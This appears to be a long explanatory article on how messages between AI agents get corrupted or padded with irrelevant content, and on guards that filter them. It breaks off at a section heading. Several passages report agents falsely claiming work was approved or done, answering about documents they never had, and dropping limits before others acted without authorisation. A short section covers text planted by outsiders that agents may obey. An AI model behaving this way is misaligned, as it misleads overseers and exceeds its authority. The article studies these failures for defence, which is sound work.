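# Contaminated messages between AI agents and the output guards that filter them

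## What are inter-agent messages, contamination and output guards?

Many AI systems divide a job among several language models. Each model works as an agent with a role, a set of instructions and often tools such as a search engine. It passes its results to the next agent, mostly as text, in an inter-agent message. An agent often sees nothing else of the earlier work, so an error in one message can mislead every later agent. An output guard is software that checks an agent's output before another agent reads it. A stricter guard stops more bad messages but also discards more good ones, and this trade-off is the main difficulty in building one.

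Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, describe a system of four agents that writes financial analysis. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An Analyst computes ratios and year-on-year changes from the Researcher's text, a Writer turns the results into a few hundred words of prose, and a Reviewer checks the prose for internal consistency. In their example, the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. The Analyst never sees the filing and computes a rise of 8.3% from the wrong number. The Writer then attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer, who has no source documents either, finds the reasoning sound and approves the report. No attacker is involved, and every agent after the first follows its instructions.

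The three hand-overs in this pipeline are channels. A channel is any path by which one agent's output becomes another's input, including a transcript that several agents share, a summary that one agent stores in memory for later use, and the result of a tool call. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a message as a record containing its content and labels for its identifier, sender, receiver, task, session, round, version and time. The labels matter because a message with flawless text can still belong to another task or an earlier round.

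The routing point comes after the sender has finished a message and before the receiver reads it. Software there decides whether and where the message goes. Zhou and colleagues put an interceptor at this point for fault injection, which means deliberately altering, delaying or removing messages in a test system to measure the effects. A working system can put a guard in the same place.

A message is contaminated when it contains content that is corrupt or irrelevant to the receiver's task. Corrupt content may be false, like the $71.2 billion, but it may also be a real cost figure that is missing its year, comes from a superseded filing, or belongs to another company but is labeled as Boeing's. Irrelevant content may be true. If the Researcher had added two pages on Boeing's order backlog, the Analyst would have had to find the one number it needed among many it did not. Relevance also depends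 on the receiver, since the Writer might have had a use for the backlog.

A guard can pass a message, repair it, hold it or reject it. The decision may be made by a simple rule or by a verifier, a model or program that judges whether work is correct. Without a guard, or if the guard makes a mistake, the run may end in silent failure, meaning that it goes wrong even though no error was signalled when the contamination arrived. The Boeing report is an example.

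### The noisy channel

Communication engineers have a well-developed theory of messages corrupted in transit. MacKay's standard textbook, *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, gives as examples a telephone line, the radio link to a spacecraft orbiting Jupiter, and a disk drive, where the receiver is the same computer at a later time. In each case a sender transmits symbols, a disturbance changes some of them, and the receiver has to work out the original message. Engineers can improve the hardware, or they can accept the noise and add redundancy, which means extra symbols that the receiver would not need if the channel were perfect.

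Redundancy can detect errors or correct them. A checksum, which detects errors, is a short number that the sender computes from the message by a fixed rule and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the computation on what arrived. If the two numbers differ, something changed in transit, and the receiver requests the message again. This works only if the receiver can reach the sender and the sender still has the original. An error-correcting code includes enough redundancy for the receiver to reconstruct the message without requesting it again.

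The simplest such code sends every bit three times and lets the receiver take a majority vote. Suppose the channel flips each bit with probability *f* = 0.1, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong only if two or three of the copies flip:

3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³ = 3 × 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.001 = 0.028

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, but the transmission rate falls to a third of what it was. MacKay puts a tolerable error rate for a disk drive at about one in 10¹⁵, which would take some sixty copies of each bit.

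The same three copies can be used to detect errors instead of correcting them. The receiver accepts a bit only when all three copies agree, and otherwise asks for it again. A wrong bit gets through a given attempt only if all three copies flip, which has probability 0.001. But the copies disagree 27% of the time, and each disagreement requires a new transmission, even though the majority vote would usually have been right. This method lets fewer errors through but adds delay, and guards between agents face a similar tradeoff.

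Better codes correct errors with fewer extra bits. The (7,4) Hamming code, also in MacKay's first chapter, sends seven bits for every four bits of message. Of the 128 possible seven-bit strings, only sixteen are codewords, the strings a sender may transmit. Any two codewords differ in at least three places. If one bit flips, the result is therefore never another codeword, so the receiver can detect the error. Exactly one codeword is a single flip away from the received string, so the receiver can also restore the original.

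### Where the analogy fails

A checksum on the Researcher's message would have matched, because the mistake was in the text from the start and nothing changed on the way to the Analyst. A matching checksum is good evidence that a message arrived unaltered, but no evidence that its content was true, complete or relevant.

Shannon and Weaver both acknowledged this limit. Shannon (1957), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, a reprint of his 1948 paper, called the meaning of messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem". In the book version, *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949), Weaver distinguished the technical problem of transmitting symbols accurately from the semantic problem of conveying the intended meaning and the problem of producing the desired effect. Shannon's mathematics applies primarily to the technical problem. The Boeing figure would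 arguably pass the semantic test as well, since the Analyst understood exactly what the Researcher had written. The fault was in how the message related to the filing.

Zhou and colleagues found experimental evidence of the gap. When they corrupted packets at the network level, they recorded no case in which an agent accepted corrupted content, presumably because checks lower in the network stack caught the corruption. They also removed required evidence from messages while leaving the rest well-formed. Of the resulting failures that had complete detection records, 76.2% were silent. When a message carrying evidence missed its deadline or never arrived, none of the failures were silent. In one run, a verifying agent accepted a message that was missing three required evidence fields.

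That run also shows how much the count depends on the definition of failure. The final answer matched the expected one, and the run failed only because the test also required supporting evidence, so the 76.2% is not a rate of wrong answers. The result does show that a message can be deliverable and readable while lacking what the receiver was supposed to have.

A milder form of the problem occurs in ordinary computer networks. Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that checks at the low levels of a system may be redundant or of little value compared with the work they take. Their example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network may drop or change bits, but the file software may also copy the data incorrectly, the processor may suffer a temporary error, or one of the machines may crash halfway. A check on the network alone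 would miss these other failures, so the natural remedy is to compare the finished copy with the original.

Such a comparison is rarely possible with agents. A file transfer succeeds when the output is identical to the input, but the Analyst's job is to produce something different from what it received. Its percentages don't appear in the Researcher's text, but that doesn't indicate an error.

A further and probably deeper obstacle is that natural language has no agreed set of codewords. A Hamming codeword with one bit changed falls outside the permitted list, but a sentence in which $63.1 billion has become $71.2 billion is still good English. The new figure is about 13% too high and, as Singh and Pawar note, within the plausible range for the industry. Some parts of a message do resemble a code. If the receiver expects fields with fixed names and types, a program can reject a message that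 lacks a field or has a word where a number belongs. This checks only the message's form, so a wrong number in the right field still passes.

Repetition does not fill the gap either. The calculation above assumed that the three copies fail independently, but all three copies of the Researcher's message would contain $71.2 billion, so a majority vote would confirm that figure. Resending repairs damage done in transit, but an error made by the sender calls for reacquisition, which means fetching the evidence again from its source.

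So the redundancy a guard needs has to come largely from outside the message. In the Boeing case it exists, because someone can look the number up. Singh and Pawar built guards that compare the figures in an agent's output with reference values and tolerate a 2% difference, so that ordinary rounding does not count as an error. Even this simple guard depends on a judgement about how much difference is acceptable. A plan, a summary of a discussion or a recommendation has no single reference value, so the guard must usually rely on a verifier's opinion.

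### The four outcomes of a guard

Whatever a guard consists of, each message that reaches it is either sound or contaminated, and the guard either passes or rejects it. This gives four outcomes. (Repairs and holds need separate accounting. Some designs also have a verdict for cases in which the check itself could not run: Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, reserve one for a badly formed call to the guard or a missing reference file, and insist that an empty piece of work counts as a rejection.)

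*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports counts for all four. Its verifier judged 229 finished retail tasks, of which 92 were correct and 137 invalid. These were tasks rather than messages between agents, but the counting works the same way.

| | Guard passes it | Guard rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 76 (sound passed) | 16 (sound rejected) |
| Contaminated | 54 (contaminated leaked) | 83 (contaminated caught) |

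Three quantities summarise the table. The false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of sound messages that the guard rejects, here 16/92 or about 17%. The leak rate, *l*, is the share of contaminated messages that it passes, 54/137 or about 39%. The base rate, *b*, is the share of arriving messages that are contaminated, 137/229 or about 60%. Together they determine how much of what the receiver gets is contaminated. This verifier caught most of the invalid work, yet 54 of the 130 items it passed, or 42%, were still invalid, because so much of what arrived was invalid.

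Neither error rate means much alone, because a guard can have a leak rate of zero by rejecting everything, or avoid rejecting sound messages by passing everything. In one batch from *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of checking programs written by language models, for example, 68 to 75 of 222 programs, depending on the condition, rejected every test case of their task, good and bad alike. Many guards fall between these extremes and have a threshold that trades one error against the other.

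### Different names for the same errors

Research papers use other names for these quantities, and the names conflict. "False positive" is the most confusing. In *PerMIT* (2026), which concerns a gate on agents' stored memory, a false positive is a harmless item that the gate wrongly stops, so the false positive rate corresponds to *r*. In *VerifierBench*, the positive cases are those that ought to pass, so a false positive would be a leak.

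The meanings of the Greek letters α and β also vary between papers. Bhardwaj and colleagues write α for the false-accept rate, *l*, and β for the false-reject rate, *r*. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) use α to limit the opposite error, the rejection of successful runs. This follows the statistical convention that α limits the wrongful rejection of a default hypothesis, which in their case is that the run is going well. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) keeps α for false accepts but uses β for the rate of *true* accepts, 1 − *r*, so a high β is desirable there but undesirable in *Bounded Loops*.

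The denominators differ as well. Singh and Pawar's "escape probability" is a leak rate as defined here, but their "false positive rate" of 0.4% is one mistaken intervention out of the 266 their guards made. Calculating *r* would require the number of correct figures the guards examined, including those they left alone. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* reports a "false-pass rate" of 21% for the same verifier whose leak rate is 39%. The 21% figure divides by all 229 tasks instead of the 137 invalid ones, and it excludes six leaked cases in which the agent had not claimed to be finished.

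## How does corrupt content get into the messages?

An error can enter a message at any point between the original evidence and the receiver. A program may misread the source file, or the sending agent may state something false. An agent that restates another's message may drop a condition from it. The software that carries messages may deliver only part of a message or send it to the wrong agent. An outsider may also plant text in a message. The point of entry matters for filtering because it determines whether, and where, a correct copy of the information still exists.

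### Misread source files

Agents often start from PDFs, spreadsheets, images or recordings, which a program must first turn into text or tables. An error at this step leaves the file intact but gives the agent a wrong version of it. Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a workflow for finding the company division with the highest revenue growth. The program that reads the table misidentifies some merged header cells, so later queries use the wrong columns and an agent computes impossible growth rates. The planning agent then retries the extraction with other settings and tries different interpretations of the table, and the run grows from three steps to nine. A format check would have passed the misread table because it was still well-formed. A check that the headers lined up, or that the values were plausible,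 would have stopped it at the start.

Mazhar and colleagues deliberately introduced such errors to measure their effects. They used 32 tasks with attached files from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require several steps of work. A coordinator, itself a language model, chose which specialised agent to run next, and the agents exchanged results through a shared workspace. The researchers ran each task with clean input and then with damaged input, keeping the prompts, tools and random seeds fixed. This produced 614 pairs of runs across GPT-5-mini, LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B. They damaged the extracted material that the agents used, not the original files, because they consider extraction errors more common than corrupted files.

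| Type of file | Damage injected |
|---|---|
| Tables | swapped columns, corrupted labels, symbols in numeric cells, duplicate rows, irrelevant extra columns, changed units |
| Documents | character-recognition errors, changed numbers, redacted text, shuffled paragraphs, encoding errors, missing sections |
| Images | blur, noise, low resolution, partial covering, reduced contrast, watermarks |
| Audio | background noise, changed speed, muffled high frequencies |

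Much of this damage leaves content that still looks plausible. If a program converts a column from dollars to thousands of dollars without updating the label, every cell still contains a number. If it drops the words "excluding tax", the sentence still reads well.

The researchers then checked whether the damage had changed the course of a run. Each run leaves a trace, an ordered log of events such as the choice of the next agent, a call to a tool or a write to shared memory. They reduced each event to a short signature, which keeps details like the name of the tool and whether the call succeeded but ignores the wording of the text. The edit distance, ED, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of signatures into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence makes short and long runs comparable:

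*d* = ED(*S*, *S′*) / max(|*S*|, |*S′*|)

Here *S* is the sequence of events from the clean run and *S′* is the one from the damaged run. *d* is 0 if the two runs took the same path and 1 if they had nothing in common. If a run grows from three events to nine and keeps the original three in order, that takes six insertions, so *d* = 6/9, or about 0.67.

Language models can respond differently to the same input, so there can be some distance between runs even without damage. When Mazhar and colleagues ran 20 of the tasks five times each on clean input, the median distance between repeats was 0 and the mean was 0.05. The spread they report implies that about a quarter of the repeat pairs differed by 0.12 or more. A small distance is therefore weak evidence that the damage had any effect, but this variation is far too small to explain a run that tripled in length.

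Comparing both the path and the final outcome with the clean run gives four groups:

| | Same outcome as the clean run | Different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Same path | 4.5% (unaffected) | 15.3% (silent corruption) |
| Changed path | 40.3% (detour with recovery) | 39.9% (disrupted and wrong) |

One case of silent corruption involved a watermark on an image. The clean and damaged runs used the same agents and tools in the same order, but the damaged run left several entries out of a list of fractions. In one detour, symbols in the numeric cells of a spreadsheet led the agents to repeat calculations and do extra fact-checking. That run reached the same answer as the clean run but took nine steps instead of three.

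Of the runs whose path changed, 80.6% switched to different agents, tools or orderings, 37.4% ran longer, and 25.3% stopped early, with some runs doing more than one. Early stopping was typical of audio tasks, where a failed transcription left later agents with nothing to work on. Damage that made a file hard to read usually showed up within the first tenth of the run. A changed number could pass through extraction and validation and alter the path only when an agent later used it in a calculation.

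Mazhar and colleagues compared how many tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, each run used relative to the clean run. Silently corrupted runs used a median of 1.0 times as many tokens as the clean run. Detours with recovery used a median of 1.5 times as many, with the middle half of them between 1.08 and 2.49. Among runs that were both disrupted and wrong, those that stopped early used 0.71 times as many tokens as the clean run, and those that ran on used 2.1 times as many.

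These costs explain why common alarms work badly here. Many agent frameworks monitor spending, failed tool calls and retries. A silently corrupted run has a normal cost and a normal sequence of steps, so it doesn't set off the alarm. A detour does, because it costs more and calls tools repeatedly. If the system then stops the run, it cuts off the retries that were about to produce the right answer.

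The table allows a rough estimate of how badly an alarm would perform if it stopped every run whose path had changed. In 55.2% of runs, the outcome differed from that of the clean run, and the alarm would miss 15.3 percentage points of these, a leak rate of 28%. The other 44.8% ended as the clean run did, and the alarm would stop 40.3 points of these, a false rejection rate of 90%. These rates apply to whole runs, not single messages. They also overstate how well the alarm would work in practice, because it would need a clean run for comparison and a working system doesn't have one.

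Token use alone is no better a guide to whether a run's answer is correct. Only 16.3% of the runs that used more than twice the clean number of tokens gave correct answers. Of the runs that used less than 1.2 times the clean number, 76.2% gave incorrect answers, so at most 23.8% were correct. Both shares are well below the 44.8% of runs that matched their clean counterparts. The definition of recovery may explain part of the gap. A damaged run counts as recovered if it reaches the same outcome as the clean run, so it would count even if both answers were wrong.

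Not all of these figures cover all three models. Detours with recovery made up 48.6% of the runs with GPT-5-mini, 38.3% with Qwen3-235B and 35.4% with LLaMA-3.1-70B, so the overall 40.3% must be pooled, and the shares for the other three outcomes presumably are too. The ranking of damage types by token use covers only GPT-5-mini. Encoding errors had the highest median, at 2.4 times the token use of clean runs, followed by watermarks at 2.1 times. Only 23.3% of the runs with encoding errors and 7.0% of those with watermarks recovered. The shares for rerouting, longer runs and early stopping come from an analysis that Mazhar and colleagues describe as focused on GPT-5-mini. The figures for token use by outcome have no model label, so they may not hold for the other two models.

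Mazhar and colleagues also warn that the exact rates depend on how they arranged the agents. They expect the broader finding, that a changed path and a wrong answer often occur separately, to hold elsewhere. That seems reasonable, since it appeared with all three models, but each percentage rests on only 32 tasks in one arrangement.

### False statements by the sending agent

If a model made something up, there may be no source to recheck, as there is when a program misreads a file. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), counts both false facts and an agent's claim to have completed a step it never performed as hallucinations. According to the survey, such a claim can arise when no available tool fits the task or the plan lacks necessary details, and the agent carries on anyway by inventing a tool or the missing values. The next agent then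 receives the false report in the same form as a true one.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, with recent models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, had private documents, and acted for a different person or organisation. The researchers did not tamper with messages, although some scenarios gave an agent a reason to mislead the others. In one contract negotiation, an agent responsible for the terms reported "Approved and filed", although the lead agent on its side had found no record of an approval where one should have been.

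An agent can also wrongly report that something is unavailable. An agent working on an antitrust case listed an expert report and a data file as not reviewed because nobody had provided them. Other agents had both, but it had never contacted them. Another agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was disabled, although it could have fetched pages through the command line. When an agent makes this kind of mistake, the others tend to accept the report and nobody tries again. Such claims are hard for a guard to check because they contain no figure to compare with a reference value. If an agent says a document is unavailable, the guard has to look for it.

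The other agents provided little protection. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent fetched a source again to test another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes repeat a calculation. The contract example may be a partial exception, since the lead agent had evidently looked for a record, though perhaps not to test the claim. The researchers also relied on automated tagging, with human checks on the more important cases, so they may have missed some exceptions. Even so, finding none in more than 2,500 runs suggests that agents rarely recheck each other's sources unless the system's designer requires it.

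### Meaning lost in restatement

Agents can also corrupt a message without adding anything false. When one agent passes work to another, it usually writes a new message instead of forwarding the old one, and it may leave out a condition that the receiver needs. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents delegating part of a task often changed their instructions by dropping, narrowing or broadening limits such as price ceilings, caps on contract renewals and approval requirements. The agents that received the altered instructions then took unauthorised actions.

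Suppose a company tells its agent to renew a software contract only if the price rises by no more than 5%, and the agent asks a second agent to renew the contract on good terms. This request contains nothing false, but it omits the limit, so the second agent could follow it and still agree to a 12% rise. A guard that reads only the request will pass it, because nothing in it shows that a limit is missing. The guard could notice the omission if it could also read the company's original instruction.

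The same thing happens to results on their way back. Lin and colleagues describe how agents that summarise earlier work for storage in memory may write summaries that are too general, leave out important details or distort the original. They also point out that agents in different roles have access to different information, which leads to vague or incomplete instructions. A short instruction may be perfectly clear to an agent with the whole conversation in front of it and ambiguous to one that receives only the instruction. (Summaries also make later checking harder, because they remove the details that a guard would check.)

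It is hard to establish how much meaning a typical restatement loses. In *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, Liu (2026) reports that relays between agents preserved 87.4% of the information on average, ranging from 70% to 100%. The paper is a single-author company preprint that promotes the company's own remedy, so the number deserves little weight. An average would also be of limited use to a guard, because a restatement that keeps 99% of the words but loses the price ceiling is worse than one that loses half the words but keeps the ceiling.

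### Delivery faults

A delivery fault affects a message after the sender has finished it. Even if the Researcher in the Boeing pipeline sends the correct cost figure, the Analyst may receive only part of the message, a stale version, two copies, or a message that belongs to another task. In each case the sender had the right information and may still have it.

Zhou and colleagues built a taxonomy of such faults that separates the source of a disturbance, the fault the receiver sees, and the consequence for the system. They extracted 57 descriptions of faults and effects from 31 communication standards, protocol specifications and earlier studies, then merged them into 29 categories. Two researchers classified the candidate categories independently, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.79 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement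 and 0 is no better than chance.

Twenty of the 29 categories describe sources. They belong to the four lower layers into which engineers conventionally divide a network: the physical medium, the local link, the route across the network, and the connection between two programs. Examples are radio interference, a lost frame on a local link, a lost packet and a broken connection. Seven categories describe what the receiving agent gets, and each has a simple equivalent in the Boeing pipeline:

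| Visible fault | What would happen to the Analyst |
|---|---|
| Timeliness | The figure arrives late or misses its deadline |
| Availability | No figure arrives |
| Semantic integrity | A readable message contains a changed figure or one from another task |
| Parseability and completeness | The message is unreadable or lacks a required part, such as the year |
| Multiplicity | The same request arrives twice |
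| Ordering and freshness | An old figure arrives in place of the current one |
| Contract validity | A field has the wrong name or type, such as a word where a number belongs |

The last two categories are consequences. System-level consequences affect how the work runs, such as when an agent fails to delegate a task or repeats an action. Semantic consequences affect the content of the work, such as when a plan drifts from its goal or an agent adopts an outdated belief. Zhou and colleagues record a semantic consequence only if a later agent accepted or used the altered information. They record whether the task succeeded separately, because a system can suffer a consequence and still finish correctly.

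The three levels need separate names because they don't correspond one to one. Zhou and colleagues disturbed the lower layers in 3,600 runs and recorded what reached the agents. In 36.0% of the runs, none of the tracked symptoms appeared. When they added a fixed delay to the network, the receiver got a late message in 58.3% of cases and a timeout in 41.7%. Irregular delays produced late messages and timeouts equally often.

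One network fault can produce several visible faults because the software between the network and the agent sets deadlines, queues messages, retries requests and matches replies to requests. The effect of a disturbance therefore depends on the state of the system when it occurs. Suppose the network delays each message by four seconds, and the receiver waits ten seconds for the sender to do its work and deliver the result. If the work takes five seconds, the message arrives after nine seconds, late but usable. If the work takes eight seconds, the receiver times out before the message arrives. The software may then repeat the request while the original message is still on its way, and the receiver may end up with two messages.

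Whether a duplicate message reaches an agent depends on how the transport software handles it. When Zhou and colleagues duplicated packets inside the network, the agents did not directly receive duplicate messages, presumably because the transport software discarded the extras. Duplicates caused by retries consistently reached the agent. The transport software treats a repeated request as new traffic, even if its content is identical.

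Inferring the cause from a visible fault is also unreliable. In these experiments, lost packets, irregular delays, temporary network splits, packets too large for the route, reset connections and stalled transfers all caused timeouts, so a guard can detect that a message is missing but usually can't determine why. Even when the network works perfectly, the agents' own software can replay an old message or attach a result to the wrong session.

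The percentages describe one testbed with particular deadlines, and a longer deadline would turn some of the timeouts into late messages. The taxonomy also leaves out errors that arise purely inside a model's reasoning, such as invented facts, though an invented figure and an altered one may reach the receiver as identical text. Zhou and colleagues went on to inject message-level faults, most of which ended in failed tasks.

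### Messages to the wrong recipient

A complete, current and true message can still go to an agent that has no use for it. Lin and colleagues attribute some of these mistakes to outdated connections, which occur when agents change roles or join the system and the routing rules don't reflect the change. Shekkizhar and colleagues observed something similar in growing teams, where adding agents frequently disrupted routing that had worked before.

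Misdirected requests do the most obvious damage, because even a sound request can produce a made-up reply if it goes to the wrong agent. In several of the scenarios that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, an agent asked another to analyse documents that only the asking agent had. Some recipients pointed out the mistake. One said that it did not have the contract and that the files were "probably on your machine". Others answered anyway, basing their analysis on assumptions from their own instructions, and did not mention that they had never had the documents. A guard that checked only the reply would have had to work out that the recipient lacked the documents, whereas a check on the request could have compared it with a list of what each agent held.

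When a misdirected message contains a statement rather than a request, the content is usually irrelevant to the receiver and can distract it even when the statement is true.

### Text planted by an outsider

Someone outside the system can also plant text where an agent will read it, such as on a web page or in a document, in the hope that the agent will treat it as an instruction. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of this and related threats, that the danger grows when agents trust each other's messages by default. One agent may forward or summarise the planted text, and another may store it in shared memory, where it can affect work much later. By then the text appears to come from inside the system. Jing and colleagues recommend that systems separate instructions from data by design and limit what each agent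 can do, instead of relying on a model to recognise hostile text. For a guard, the main difference from accidental corruption is that an attacker can adapt to it, so a leak rate measured on accidental errors is a poor guide to how many deliberate ones would get through.

### How often do these faults occur without injection?

Fault injection measures what happens after an error enters a system, but the experimenter decides how often errors enter. Mazhar and colleagues damaged the input in all 614 of their comparisons, so their results cannot be used to estimate how often programs misread files in ordinary use. That estimate would require records from systems without injected errors.

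The best-known collection of such records is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Cemri and colleagues examined more than 200 traces from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems and identified 14 ways the systems failed. Specification problems, such as unclear tasks or roles, made up 41.77% of the recorded failures. Misalignment between agents made up 36.94%, and verification failures, where the system did not properly check its own work, made up 21.30%. A later version of the paper, published at NeurIPS the same year, renamed the specification category "system design issues".

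The 36.94% for misalignment is a share of recorded failures, not of runs or messages. The categories also fit contamination only loosely. An agent that ignores a sound message counts as misaligned, even though nothing corrupt has entered the system. An unclear task description counts as a specification problem, but it may well lead an agent to write something false. So the misalignment share can't serve as an upper or a lower limit on the share of failures that corrupt messages cause. The study does show that problems between agents account for a large part of the failures even when nobody injects them.

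The models in its NeurIPS version (GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama) are also old by now, and current models probably make some of these mistakes less often. Shekkizhar and colleagues collected runs showing that false reports, altered instructions and misdirected requests still occur with 2026 models. But they designed their scenarios to expose failures, and they say their claims are about which failures occur, not how often.

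None of these studies gives the base rate, *b*, of contaminated messages. It probably varies widely between systems, since a pipeline that reads scanned invoices has more chances to misread a number than one that queries a database. Anyone who installs a guard will have to estimate *b* by checking a sample of their system's messages against the sources.

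## What does irrelevant content do, and can it be filtered out?

Irrelevant content mostly gets into messages because sending everything is easier than choosing what to send. If the Researcher in the Boeing pipeline forwards its whole transcript, the Writer receives search results, abandoned calculations and pages of the filing along with the dozen figures it needs. This material is harder to filter than false content, because no source document shows what the Writer will need.

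### How unneeded material accumulates

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three ways for agents to share earlier work: pass on the full history, pass on a summary, or search the history for relevant excerpts. A full history leaves nothing out, but it is expensive and quickly fills the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once.

Broadcasting makes the problem grow faster. In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) counts the messages read by *K* agents over *T* rounds. If each agent reads only what the others wrote in the previous round, the total is *K*(*K* − 1)(*T* − 1). If every round repeats all earlier messages to everyone, the total is ½*K*²*T*(*T* − 1). With five agents and ten rounds, repeating all earlier messages raises the total from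 180 to 1,125, and each agent has 45 earlier messages to read in the final round instead of four.

Tool results add still more. When a coding agent opens a file or runs a search, the software usually pastes the whole output into the agent's history and includes that history in every later call to the model. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) reports token use on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-Next read an average of 5.3 million input tokens per task over 132 calls, or about 40,000 per call.

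### How much accuracy does it cost?

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* that one irrelevant sentence in an arithmetic problem could be enough to make a model fail. Current models still have trouble with irrelevant text. Hayashi and Shin (2026), in *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, gave two models 180 requests from simulated users. For each request, the model had to choose which of four replies suited the user best, and the choice depended on something the user had mentioned in a long conversation history. The researchers varied only how much of the history the model received:

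| What the model received | Average characters | GPT-5.6-terra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 30 | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Full history | 156,594 | 43.3% | 54.4% |
| Sentences most similar to the request | 7,331 | 40.6% | 54.4% |
| Summary by a language model | 8,649 | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Only the relevant passage | 1,780 | 58.9% | 70.0% |

Both models did 15.6 percentage points better with the relevant passage alone than with the full history, which also contained that passage. Distraction may not explain the whole gap, because a model given a single passage can guess that it matters. The test involved one assistant rather than a team, but an agent that receives another agent's full transcript is in much the same position.

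In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added different kinds of distracting text to 2,766 questions from 11 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 on the clean questions, 70.8 with unrelated documents, 62.5 with unrelated chat histories, and 48.0 with text that resembled the question but did not help to answer it. These are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores. The ordinary mean fell less between the clean questions and the look-alike text, from 80.2 to 57.0. The drop varied widely by task. The look-alike text lowered the model's score from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics and from 74.8 to 25.2 on retail customer service.

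Lee and colleagues also gave models tools such as a document search and let them work in several steps. This improved results on clean questions, but with distracting text the agents did worse than the same models without tools. The researchers suggest that an agent treats distracting text as evidence, builds it into a partial conclusion, and then searches for more material on the wrong subject. They tested models from 2025, and newer ones may resist distraction better.

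### Volume and resemblance

The amount of extra text seems to matter less than how closely it resembles what the receiver is looking for. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about long documents, with and without other documents of 10 to 40 pages each. GPT-5-mini answered 76.3% correctly with the right document alone, 74.8% with four unrelated documents added, and 70.7% with four on the same topic added. Gemini 3.5 Flash, however, did slightly better with four similar documents than with four unrelated ones.

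*GraphNIAH* (2026) found no significant change in performance when the context grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6-Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, and a larger sample might show that this drop is real. The comparison starts at 200,000 tokens, so it doesn't measure how much the first 200,000 reduced performance.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested whether small models could find the code in a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" when it was hidden in a long text. When the surrounding text was 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was right at least 96% of the time. When the surrounding text was made of statements of the same form, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. But some of those statements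 gave a different code for the river, so the model had no way to tell which was right. In shorter texts without a second code for the river, accuracy stayed at 97% or above. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from contradiction, which is closer to corrupt content than to irrelevant content.

Clear labels can help the receiver ignore similar material. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) found in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* that similar distractors hurt five open models' performance on word problems and analogies, but not when the question named the people or things that identified the right passage. Mixing the sentences of several word problems together also lowered accuracy, from 89.5% to 55.1%, although all the information was still there. A transcript that interleaves messages from several agents could have a similar but probably milder effect, because each message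 stays in one piece.

Even unrelated text can affect a model's predictions. Before a model chooses its next word, it gives each candidate a score called a logit. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) placed "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is", and the score for "Berlin" fell by 1.1. That cuts the odds of "Berlin" against a word with an unchanged score to about a third of what they were. The researchers traced part of the interference to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Stopping about ten of them from reading the irrelevant text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on four tasks. This requires access to the model's internals, but a guard between agents can usually change only the messages the model receives.

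### Fixed fields and references

One way to send less is to give messages a fixed form. In the Boeing pipeline, the Analyst could accept only a company, an item, a value, a unit, a year and a page number. The Researcher would then have nowhere to put two pages on the order backlog. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also recommends labelling each message with its purpose, such as "inform", "request" or "failure", so that the receiver doesn't mistake a finding for an instruction. But a fixed form also excludes useful information that its designer didn't foresee. If Boeing had restated an earlier year's costs, the Researcher would need somewhere to mention it, such as a notes field, but could then put the backlog pages there too.

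Another way is to send a reference to a file in place of its text. The software saves a tool result in shared storage, and the message contains only its location, its version and a short description. The receiver reads the description and opens the part it needs. Another agent may change the file after the sender has read it, but the receiver can detect the change if the message includes a checksum. The receiver also needs permission to open the file, and it has to recognise from the description that the file is worth opening.

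*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) used a stricter version of the same idea. Each fact had an identifier. The sending agent chose which identifiers to send, and a program copied the corresponding values into the message. This prevented the agent from misquoting a fact, though it could still choose the wrong one.

### Summaries for the recipient

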